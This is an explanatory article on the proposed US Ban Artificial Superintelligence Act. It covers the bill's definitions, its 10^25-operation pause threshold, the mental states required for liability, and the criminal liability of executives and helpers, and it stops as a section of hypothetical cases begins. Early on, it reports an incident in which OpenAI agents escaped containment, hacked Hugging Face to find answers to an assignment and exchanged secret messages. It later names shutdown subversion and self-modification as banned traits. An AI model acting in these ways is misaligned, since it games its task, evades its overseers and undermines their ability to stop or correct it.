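# Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

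## The bill and its two versions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would make it a federal crime to build or deploy certain artificial intelligence systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Congress has not passed it. The bill's sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September.

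The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers artificial superintelligence, roughly defined as a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also covers systems well short of that if they show any of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, and that using it only inside a company would count as deploying it.

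The pause applies to "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. On that account, the pause would have no fixed end date, so a slow Senate confirmation or a small budget for the department could prolong it.

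After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need federal permission, called a charter, from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers, and would work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence.

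Violating either the ban or the pause would carry penalties. People could go to prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that commonly means ending a firm's legal right to operate.

### From the September 3 summary to the introduced text

The sponsors first described these penalties on 3 September, when they issued a press release about "forthcoming legislation" and a one-page outline, the September 3 summary. Axios noted the same day, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, that the bill's level of support was unclear because the full text had not been released. OpenAI released its Astra model that Thursday, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the term for AI that equals human reasoning.

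The sponsors' main example was an incident that became public in July. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to an assignment. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not name Hugging Face, but it adds that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

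Sanders and Casar also cited the companies' own earlier promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI made comparable statements in 2025. The sponsors said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to follow through, and they presented the bill as a way to make voluntary commitments binding. Later that month, Casar told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

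The bill's text followed on Wednesday 23 September. The Associated Press received it first, and its story, which ABC News ran as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), reported endorsements from several current employees of AI companies. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned about the same risks, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach".

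The bill had no number on the day of its release. The Senate later numbered it S. 5493, and Schlangen's article of 19 November links to the copy under that number on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. Govinfo labels this copy as the version introduced in the Senate during the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. Of the two versions, the introduced text is the only one that Congress could enact or a prosecutor could enforce.

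The September 3 summary and the introduced text differ in ways that matter for criminal liability. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Accounts of the introduced text describe a system that exceeds human performance, which narrows the ban. The introduced text also widens the ban in another way. Under the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, which suggests that a company could keep a system once it had removed the capability. The sponsors' press release of the same day instead put systems with such capabilities under the ban itself. The introduced text follows the press release and makes a system unlawful if it has even one listed trait.

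The penalty language also changed. Under the summary's one sentence on penalties, any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. The summary doesn't specify what that person would have to know or intend. Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties in the introduced text cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The Associated Press, working from that text, wrote that violations could bring up to 20 years "in some cases", a qualification missing from the summary.

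### What a criminal penalty requires

A missing line about knowledge or intent is a serious gap, because a crime in American law normally requires both an act, such as training a model or selling access to it, and a mental state. The mental state, or *mens rea*, is what the accused intended, knew or disregarded at the time. For example, a warehouse worker who loads a crate without knowing there is cocaine hidden inside is not guilty of drug trafficking.

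Lawyers usually rank mental states on a scale that comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Purpose is the most blameworthy, and means the person wants the result. Knowledge comes next, and means the person is practically certain of the result but may not want it. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence, the least blameworthy, means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The further down the scale a statute goes, the more people it can cover. If the Sanders–Casar bill does extend to recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that someone at a company saw a serious risk of building a forbidden system and went ahead without good reason, but not that anyone meant to build one.

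Each fact that a statute requires is an element of the offence. The prosecution must prove every element to a unanimous jury beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in American law. A civil case, in which one party seeks money or a court order from another, is usually decided by the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. This difference could decide a case about AI in which experts disagree over whether a model has a listed trait. If the jury found the government's expert somewhat more convincing, that would be enough for a civil judgment but not for a conviction.

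Civil and criminal penalties also differ in kind. A regulator can impose or seek civil penalties such as fines, the loss of a licence or an order to stop an activity, none of which involves prison or a criminal record. In a federal criminal case, the Department of Justice brings the charge, and for a serious offence it must first persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. Prison for individuals is clearly a criminal penalty. The corporate death penalty could be either, since a court might impose it on a company after a conviction, or a regulator might reach the same result by withdrawing a charter. It is unclear from the September 3 summary which the sponsors intended.

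"Up to 20 years" is a statutory maximum, the longest sentence a court may impose for the offence. A judge may choose any lawful sentence below it, which can mean no prison at all unless the statute also sets a minimum.

The Constitution also forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. A developer who finished training a model before the bill became law could not go to prison for the training. But possession is also on Schlangen's list of forbidden acts, and a person who still holds a forbidden system when a ban takes effect commits a new act each day they keep it. Whether a company could be punished for keeping such a model on its servers would therefore depend on any grace period or exemption in the law.

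### Where the bill stands in December 2026

None of these penalties is in force. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. S. 5493 will lapse unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it in the next four weeks, and there is no sign that they will. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and have to go through the whole legislative process again. They could also change the text, including the penalties.

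The new Congress will be friendlier to the bill. The Associated Press gave it "long odds" in September because Republicans controlled Congress, but Democrats won both houses on 3 November and will soon take control. They will hold 260 House seats to the Republicans' 175, according to *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus' progressive agenda* (2026), a Texas Tribune story that ran in The Gilmer Mirror. Casar will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which will have more than 100 members, and he will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries.

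Majority support in Congress would not guarantee that the bill becomes law. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has described the technology as a race that the United States must win. If he vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House, so even a united Democratic caucus would need 30 Republicans. Under current Senate rules, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

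Some Democrats still want to move quickly. On 4 November, the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona posted on X that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, contains no bill number or date, so it is a call for priority more than for a vote. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, for the news site Semafor, that progressives already saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates when the text came out.

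In the Texas Tribune interview, published on 4 December, the two major items Casar expected to pass in the first months were a minimum wage of $20 to $25 an hour and a ban on stock trading by politicians, neither of which concerns AI.

Since the election, Casar has talked about a narrower AI bill than S. 5493. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. The day after the estimate came out, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really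 important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republican votes.

The skinny bill is so far only an idea, and Reason's 19 November article on it cites no bill text or penalties. When asked in the interview how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the September bill. This suggests that the drafters may borrow from it, because the first of the six precursor traits in S. 5493 is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The 20-year term might not carry over, since a bill meant to win Republican votes could just as well rely on civil fines or an order to stop.

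A second proposal on the same subject does include criminal penalties. In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was preparing a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and make some violations crimes, according to a CNBC report relayed in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) likewise describes the ban as temporary. Khanna's plan is separate from Casar's skinny bill and predates it by more than a month.

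## What the bill would make a crime

The permanent ban in S. 5493 depends on what an AI system can do, and the temporary pause depends on how much computation went into training it. As press accounts describe the bill, a small program with a forbidden ability would break the ban even if it cost very little to train, while a very large model with no forbidden ability would fall only under the pause.

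### The definition of superintelligence

The bill defines a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. Stan reports that the first is beating people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the second is being able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The Associated Press story on the bill's release, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describes the same two tests.

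The performance test needs a list of tasks, because "most" implies a count. A chess engine clearly fails the test, since it beats every human at only one task, but a general-purpose model is harder to classify. Suppose a court accepted a list of 100 cognitive tasks and the model won at 51 of them. It would count as superintelligent. If someone then split one of its losing tasks into five, it would have won at 51 of 104 and would no longer qualify. The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with, because it might outperform the typical adult at most tasks and still lose to a specialist in every field.

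The catastrophe test depends on ability, so a system could meet it without harming anyone. The system must be able both to make a plan and to carry it out. A model that could only write text on an isolated computer might produce a workable plan but have no means of acting on it. The same model might have the means if it were connected to the internet, a bank account and a laboratory's ordering system. If the word "system" covers those connections, a person could create an unlawful system by adding them to a lawful model.

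The September 3 summary set a lower bar for the performance test. It covered systems that match or outperform people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", while the introduced text requires a system to outperform people across most of them. A system that outperformed people at 30 of 100 tasks might satisfy the older wording but not the newer one. The sponsors' descriptions also differed on the day of the announcement. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which does not mention systems that match it.

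Sanders and Casar's summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. The definition that Stan and Cappelletti report has no such phrase, which could help developers who rely on safeguards. Companies often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the model can sometimes undo that training easily. Under the summary, the ease of undoing it would have counted against the developer. Under the introduced text, the developer could argue that the system should be judged with its safeguards on. Prosecutors would answer that a model trained to refuse a request still has the ability to carry it out.

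The catastrophe test also changed. In the summary, it covered the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The reported definition adds the destruction of humanity but does not mention the government. That omission probably narrows the test, because a system could plausibly undermine one government, for example by spreading disinformation before an election, without being able to disempower humanity.

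### The six precursor characteristics

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Most prosecutions under the ban would probably concern these precursors, since a system can have one long before it outperforms people at most tasks.

The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason observes that people could argue over how much acceleration is great, while the word "automate" has no such qualifier. It is also unclear how much of the research a system must automate. Engineers have long used software to choose the settings of a neural network, which automates one step of AI research. If one step is enough, the trait covers some ordinary tools. If the system must automate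 the whole process, the trait covers only a system that could choose a research question, run the experiments and build a better model without people. The words "greatly accelerate" cover some cases in between, such as an assistant that leaves researchers in charge but doubles their pace.

This trait also covers more than recursive self-improvement, the target of Casar's slogan "Ban RSI". Reason found that the bill uses that term only once and does not define it. A system that designed better image-recognition software for a hospital, but never worked on its own successor, would not be improving itself, yet it might still have the capacity to automate AI research.

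A second listed trait concerns hacking. In their September press release, the sponsors wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", and Reason identifies this ability as one of the six traits. Security firms hire testers with this skill to break into clients' networks with permission. The September 3 summary referred to "unauthorized cyberattacks", which would exclude such testing. A trait defined by ability would cover more, because a program that can find an unknown flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. Unless the bill's wording depends on authorisation, a security company could hold an unlawful system even if it used it only for lawful work.

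The bill probably also covers self-modification, since Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. That description would fit a system that retrains itself or rewrites the program that runs it. It might also fit an AI agent that edits its own standing instructions or writes itself new software tools, which is far more common.

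Resistance to being switched off may be among the other three. The statement that Gizmodo quotes described a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", and the September 3 summary named the same ability. In a criminal case, though, only the wording of the list in S. 5493 would count, not the sponsors' earlier descriptions.

Lawyers would also dispute whether the general phrase "could lead to" covers only the six listed traits. If the bill says that a precursor "means" those traits, the list is complete. If it says that precursors "include" them, prosecutors could argue that an unlisted trait, such as long-term memory, also leads towards superintelligence. Reason describes the prohibition as applying to "those traits", which suggests that the list is complete. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's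 favour, also supports that reading.

The phrase could help defendants if it is a separate requirement. Prosecutors would then have to show both that a system can hack computers and that this ability could lead to superintelligence. A defendant with a small, specialised hacking program would have a strong argument against the second point. But if Congress has already decided that each of the six traits could lead to superintelligence, prosecutors would only have to show that the system can hack computers.

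### Develop, possess, fund, deploy

The September 3 summary described a ban only on developing and deploying artificial superintelligence, as did the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that day. The introduced text also bans possessing and funding it, which extends the ban beyond the companies that build and sell AI to people who only hold a copy or supply money.

Developing a system most obviously means training it. But developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it during or after training, so a company might finish developing a banned system before anyone there knows that it is one. Whether that is a crime depends on the mental state the bill requires.

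Possession would most naturally mean holding a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Some companies publish their weights for free download, so thousands of people may have copies of a single model. A customer who sends questions to a chatbot over the internet has no copy and probably possesses nothing. In drug and gun cases, however, federal courts also recognise constructive possession, which means having the power and intention to control something without physically holding it. On that principle, a manager who controls access to weights on a rented server could possess them without having them on their own computer.

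The possession ban could also apply to people trying to make AI safer. An outside laboratory testing a copy of a model for hacking ability would possess a forbidden system if the test found that ability. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which suggests that the sponsors expected someone to hand such systems over. A workable law would need to protect a person who reports a system and keeps it intact until officials arrive.

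Funding could include a parent company's budget for computer chips, a venture capital investment or a research grant. A very broad reading could even include a customer's monthly subscription, though a court would probably want a closer link between the money and the forbidden system. Investors usually pay long before training begins, when nobody can be certain what the finished model will be able to do. Their liability would depend largely on whether the legal test was what they knew when they paid.

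Deployment ordinarily means selling access to a model or building it into a product. The bill also covers internal use, such as writing a company's own code or planning its experiments. If it didn't, a company could keep its strongest system from the public and still use it to automate AI research, the first ability on the bill's list.

### The pause and the 10^25 threshold

The pause uses a simpler measure than the ban, a threshold of 10^25 training operations. An operation is a basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The September 3 summary described a pause on "advanced AI development" but gave no threshold. The figure first appears in documents from later that month.

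Researchers estimate the training computation of a language model with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does for each parameter on each token. Producing a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about twice as many, or four.

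A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would be 20% over the threshold, because 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The table applies the formula to this example and to three real models, using the sizes their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Over the line? |
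|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Worked example | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The method of counting matters for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a common design that saves computation. Someone who put the total into the formula by mistake would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was well over the threshold. The formula gives only an estimate, so a company near the threshold would need a record of the operations its chips actually performed.

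The threshold is high for an individual but not for a company. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor since 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a typical training run. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips, and cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, and there are certainly more now.

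Other legislation uses similar thresholds, but with milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to do extra safety work. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Sanders–Casar threshold is a tenth of California's, and the definition that Stan reports has no minimum cost. A $14 million training run would therefore have been exempt under the California bill but subject to the federal pause.

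Whether a company crosses a threshold based on computation also depends on which operations count. Many companies fine-tune a model, which means adapting one that someone else has trained by training it a little further. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B might add only a thousandth to its total. The company would be far below the threshold if the bill counted only these new operations, but would be developing an advanced AI system if the bill added them to Meta's. California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, explicitly includes later fine-tuning in the count, and a criminal statute would need to be at least as clear.

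The pause applies to development, according to Cappelletti. On that wording, a company could keep selling an advanced system it had already finished, as long as the system had no precursor trait, but it would have to stop training that system further. The pause would take effect at once, so a company in the middle of a large training run when the bill became law would have to halt the run that day or break the law.

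Some critics of the ban find the pause easier to accept. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the September 3 announcement before the bill's text existed. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, even for several years, and that the country certainly needed an AI agency. He opposed the permanent ban, partly because the United States would impose it alone. The distinction matters for the criminal provisions because any offence of breaking the pause would end with the pause, while building a forbidden system would remain a crime until Congress repealed the law.

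### Charters and approvals

After the pause, companies would need a charter, which covers the company, and a separate approval, which covers a single system. A company with a valid charter could still break the law by releasing a system too early.

A charter would probably not excuse a breach of the ban. Reason describes the ban as applying to every person, and permission to build large systems would not cover forbidden ones. A company could follow every rule in its charter and still end up with a system that is illegal for anyone to possess. Larger training runs tend to improve many of a model's abilities at once, including programming, and a model that programs well enough may be able to automate AI research.

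### Which breaches carry a prison term

Under the September 3 summary, people who broke any part of the bill would face prison, and companies would face the corporate death penalty. A researcher who trained a harmless translation model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations during the pause would face the same maximum sentence as one who deliberately built a superintelligence. The summary includes no fines and no lesser offence for minor breaches.

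Cappelletti's qualification "in some cases" suggests that the introduced text draws more distinctions. The phrase could mean that only some duties carry prison. It could also mean merely that the law would imprison people and not companies, or that an innocent mistake would not be a crime. Reason gives some support to this last reading by describing the criminal penalties as limited to intentional and reckless violations. It also mentions chartered companies when discussing those penalties, which suggests that the risk of prison would continue after the pause.

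| Breach | Under the September 3 summary | Under the introduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or deploying superintelligence | Up to 20 years; corporate death penalty | Prison very likely, if at least reckless |
| Developing or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Unclear | Prison likely, if at least reckless |
| Possessing or funding a forbidden system | Not listed as a breach | Prison likely, if at least reckless |
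| Developing advanced AI during the pause | Up to 20 years; corporate death penalty | Prison possible |
| Building or selling advanced AI without a charter | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Deploying an advanced system without approval | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The entries for the introduced text are inferences from the press accounts. Prison penalties are most likely where the bill bans something outright. They are least certain for charter and approval breaches, because regulators usually deal with licensing problems through fines and orders. But Congress sometimes makes it a crime to operate without a licence. Running a money-transfer business without a required state licence, for example, is a federal felony with a maximum sentence of five years. If the bill also made it a crime to operate without a charter, it could still set a maximum much lower than 20 years.

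### Attempts and workarounds

It is unclear whether the introduced text keeps the September 3 summary's words about attempts and circumvention. Omitting them would matter, because trying to commit a federal crime is itself a crime only if a statute makes it one.

Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips to train a forbidden system, but the training run fails after a week. If the law covers attempts, prosecutors would have to prove that the people responsible intended to commit the offence and took a substantial step towards it. Starting the run would almost certainly count as a substantial step. Without an attempt clause, prosecutors might argue that "develop" already includes unfinished work. They could also charge conspiracy under the general federal statute, which applies when two or more people agree to commit a federal offence and at least one of them acts on the agreement. The maximum sentence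 under that statute is usually five years, compared with 20 under the bill.

Circumvention would cover schemes that comply with the law's wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a company might split a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations into two stages of 6 × 10^24, have a different subsidiary carry out each stage, and claim that neither had reached 10^25. A clause against circumvention would let prosecutors treat the two stages as one project without first winning an argument about how to count the operations.

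A company might also try to avoid the ban by moving the work abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If the bill did not cover work abroad, a company might train a forbidden system in another country without breaking the ban, though funding or directing the work from California could still count as conduct in the United States. The September 3 summary dealt with foreign development through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls, which would not by themselves make an American's work overseas a crime.

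### Research, government and defence

The ban described in the September 3 summary covers any "person or entity" and has no exemptions, even for universities, nonprofit groups or safety researchers. Reason likewise reports that under the introduced text "no person" may do the forbidden acts. If the bill has no research exemption elsewhere, a university that trained a system with a precursor trait to study the danger would commit the same offence as a company that trained one for profit.

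Government agencies may be exempt even if the bill does not explicitly exempt them. In federal statutes, the word "person" normally includes companies but not the government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 2019 in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could challenge a patent under the law at issue. By the same reasoning, the Department of Defense could argue that the ban does not stop it from developing or possessing a forbidden system. Congress could rule out this argument by defining "person" to include federal agencies.

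Defence contractors would have a weaker argument. A private company is still a "person" when it works for the Pentagon, so it would need an exemption in the bill or permission under some other law. Without either, the Pentagon might be allowed to hold a system that its usual suppliers could not legally build.

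## Who could go to prison

The sponsors' first description of the penalties did not limit who could go to prison. Their initial press release, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers "any person or entity", which would include a junior programmer as well as a chief executive. Sanders talked mainly about executives, saying in a statement quoted by Stan that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Gizmodo took the prison term to be for "the individuals in charge", but neither his words nor Gizmodo's legally limit who could be imprisoned.

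The introduced text starts just as broadly, with a rule that "no person" may do the forbidden acts. But when Reason discusses the criminal penalties, it singles out "policymakers at federally chartered AI companies", which suggests that the bill has a separate rule for the people who run those companies. For everyone else, the main protection would be the mental state that prosecutors have to prove, which is at least recklessness according to Reason.

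### What counts as reckless

Suppose a research manager approves the training of a model, and the finished model can automate AI research, the first forbidden trait. If the manager wanted a model that could do this, they acted with intent. If tests on a smaller version had made the result practically certain, the manager acted with knowledge. If the tests had suggested a one-in-three chance and the manager went ahead anyway, that was probably reckless. A manager who never thought about the question, though a careful one would have, was only negligent, which would not be enough for a conviction.

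The last two managers differ in whether they were aware of the risk. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that recklessness also involves a "gross deviation" from accepted standards. So prosecutors would have to show that the manager saw the risk and that taking it fell far short of how a responsible person would behave.

The second point could be hard to prove, because every leading company in the industry takes similar risks and a defendant would argue that they did what their competitors did. But the definition comes from the Model Penal Code, where the standard is how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, and an industry can't make a risk acceptable just by taking it routinely. A jury would also have to decide how large a chance is "substantial". It might count a much smaller chance as substantial for a system that could destroy humanity than for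 one that speeds up research.

Congress can still punish recklessness after *Borden*, because the decision rested on the wording of one law. Charles Borden faced a 15-year minimum sentence under that law, which covered people with three earlier violent felonies, and one of his was a reckless assault in Tennessee. The Court held that this assault did not count, because the law required the use of force "against the person of another", and a reckless person does not aim force at anyone.

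Under existing federal law, someone who tampers with food or medicine in reckless disregard of the danger to others, and with extreme indifference to it, can get up to 20 years in prison if a person is seriously injured. The maximum is higher if someone dies, and 10 years if nobody is injured. S. 5493 appears to allow 20 years even if the system has hurt nobody.

The defendant would have to be aware of a risk that the system had a forbidden trait, but probably would not have to know that the trait was forbidden, because ignorance of the law is rarely a defence. An engineer who knows that a model can break into computers could therefore be guilty without having heard of the bill.

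### When a statute names no mental state

The bill might require recklessness for some acts but name no mental state for others, such as possession. When a law names no mental state, courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to imprison people who did not know the facts that made their conduct a crime.

In the leading case, *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a gun owner knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Harold Staples owned an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot each time the user pulls the trigger. His had some parts from a military rifle and could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun, and he had not registered it. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The statute did not mention knowledge, but one of the Court's reasons for requiring it was the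 severity of the penalty, up to 10 years in prison, which is half the maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill.

A model's abilities are even harder to discover from its weights than a rifle's are from the gun itself. Someone can use a model for years to translate letters without learning that it can also find flaws in software. If the ban on possession did not specify a mental state, *Staples* would be a strong argument that a conviction requires the owner to have known about the trait that made the model illegal.

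The Court extended this approach in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and lost his right to be in the country when his university dismissed him. He stayed, and later fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and punishes those who "knowingly" violate the rule. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Rehaif knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully. By the same reasoning, a ban on "knowingly" possessing a forbidden system would normally require proof that the owner knew the system had the forbidden trait, not just that the file was on their computer.

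But the presumption applies only where Congress was unclear. If the bill says that recklessness is enough for possession, courts will apply that standard. A defendant could therefore be better off if the bill didn't specify a mental state, because a court might then require knowledge.

### Executives who did not know

Some federal laws allow courts to convict executives who knew nothing about a violation. Under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, prosecutors have to show only that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

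The doctrine comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below standard. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, although there was no proof that he knew about the shipments. It reasoned that the public could not protect itself against bad drugs, so the law could put the burden of protecting the public on people with a "responsible share" in selling them.

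The Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about the problem. When inspectors returned, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to fix it. The Court also recognised a defence for an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation.

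Park was fined $250. The offence was a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison for a first conviction. Executives convicted this way seldom go to prison. Exceptions include Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son whose Iowa egg business caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and each was sentenced to three months. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

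According to Reason, prosecutors would have to prove that most defendants under S. 5493 were at least reckless. A chief executive who was unaware of any serious risk would therefore have a defence that Park did not have. The rule on policymakers might be different. It adds little to the general offence if it makes them liable only for their own reckless decisions, but it is much closer to *Park* if it makes them liable for whatever happens under their authority.

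Congress has written the responsible corporate officer doctrine into statutes before. The criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act, for example, define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". Similar words in S. 5493 would make it easier to hold an executive criminally liable for a violation they took no direct part in, though prosecutors might still have to prove a mental state.

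Courts would probably not read the bill to allow 20 years in prison without proof of any guilty mind. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court contrasted serious felonies with the minor regulatory offences for which it had allowed convictions without such proof, and suggested that Congress would have to say so clearly if it wanted a felony to require no guilty mind. With a 20-year maximum, the bill would need very clear wording for a court to convict a policymaker on the *Park* standard. Even then, the defendant could argue that so long a sentence violated due process.

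### Helpers and partners

Under the general federal law on aiding and abetting, anyone who helps commit, orders or encourages a federal crime faces the same maximum sentence as the person who commits it. That law applies automatically to new offences, so the Sanders–Casar bill would not need a clause on helpers.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal in which someone fired a gun, the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend the whole crime to happen and must know its key facts early enough to walk away. A cloud company that rented out 20,000 chips without knowing what its customer was training would not be an accomplice. If its managers learned that the customer was building a forbidden system and supplied more chips to help finish it, they could be accomplices.

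The standard for aiding and abetting is higher than recklessness, so prosecutors would often do better to charge a helper with "developing" or "funding" the system. Aiding and abetting would matter more for people whose help fits none of the listed acts, such as a consultant who teaches a company how to hide its chips from inspectors.

Conspiracy requires an agreement, and a company's ordinary planning could supply plenty of evidence of one. Working there would not make an employee a conspirator unless they joined an agreement whose criminal aim they knew about. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), courts can also convict a conspirator of foreseeable crimes that partners commit to advance the plan. Daniel Pinkerton was found guilty of untaxed-liquor offences that his brother Walter had committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison for something else. Under the same rule, someone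 who agreed to build a forbidden system could face the full 20 years for a partner's work on it, even though the conspiracy charge usually carries no more than five.

### Four hypothetical cases

The four cases below show how these rules would work. In each, the ban is in force, recklessness is enough for every forbidden act, and the model at issue turns out to be able to automate AI research.

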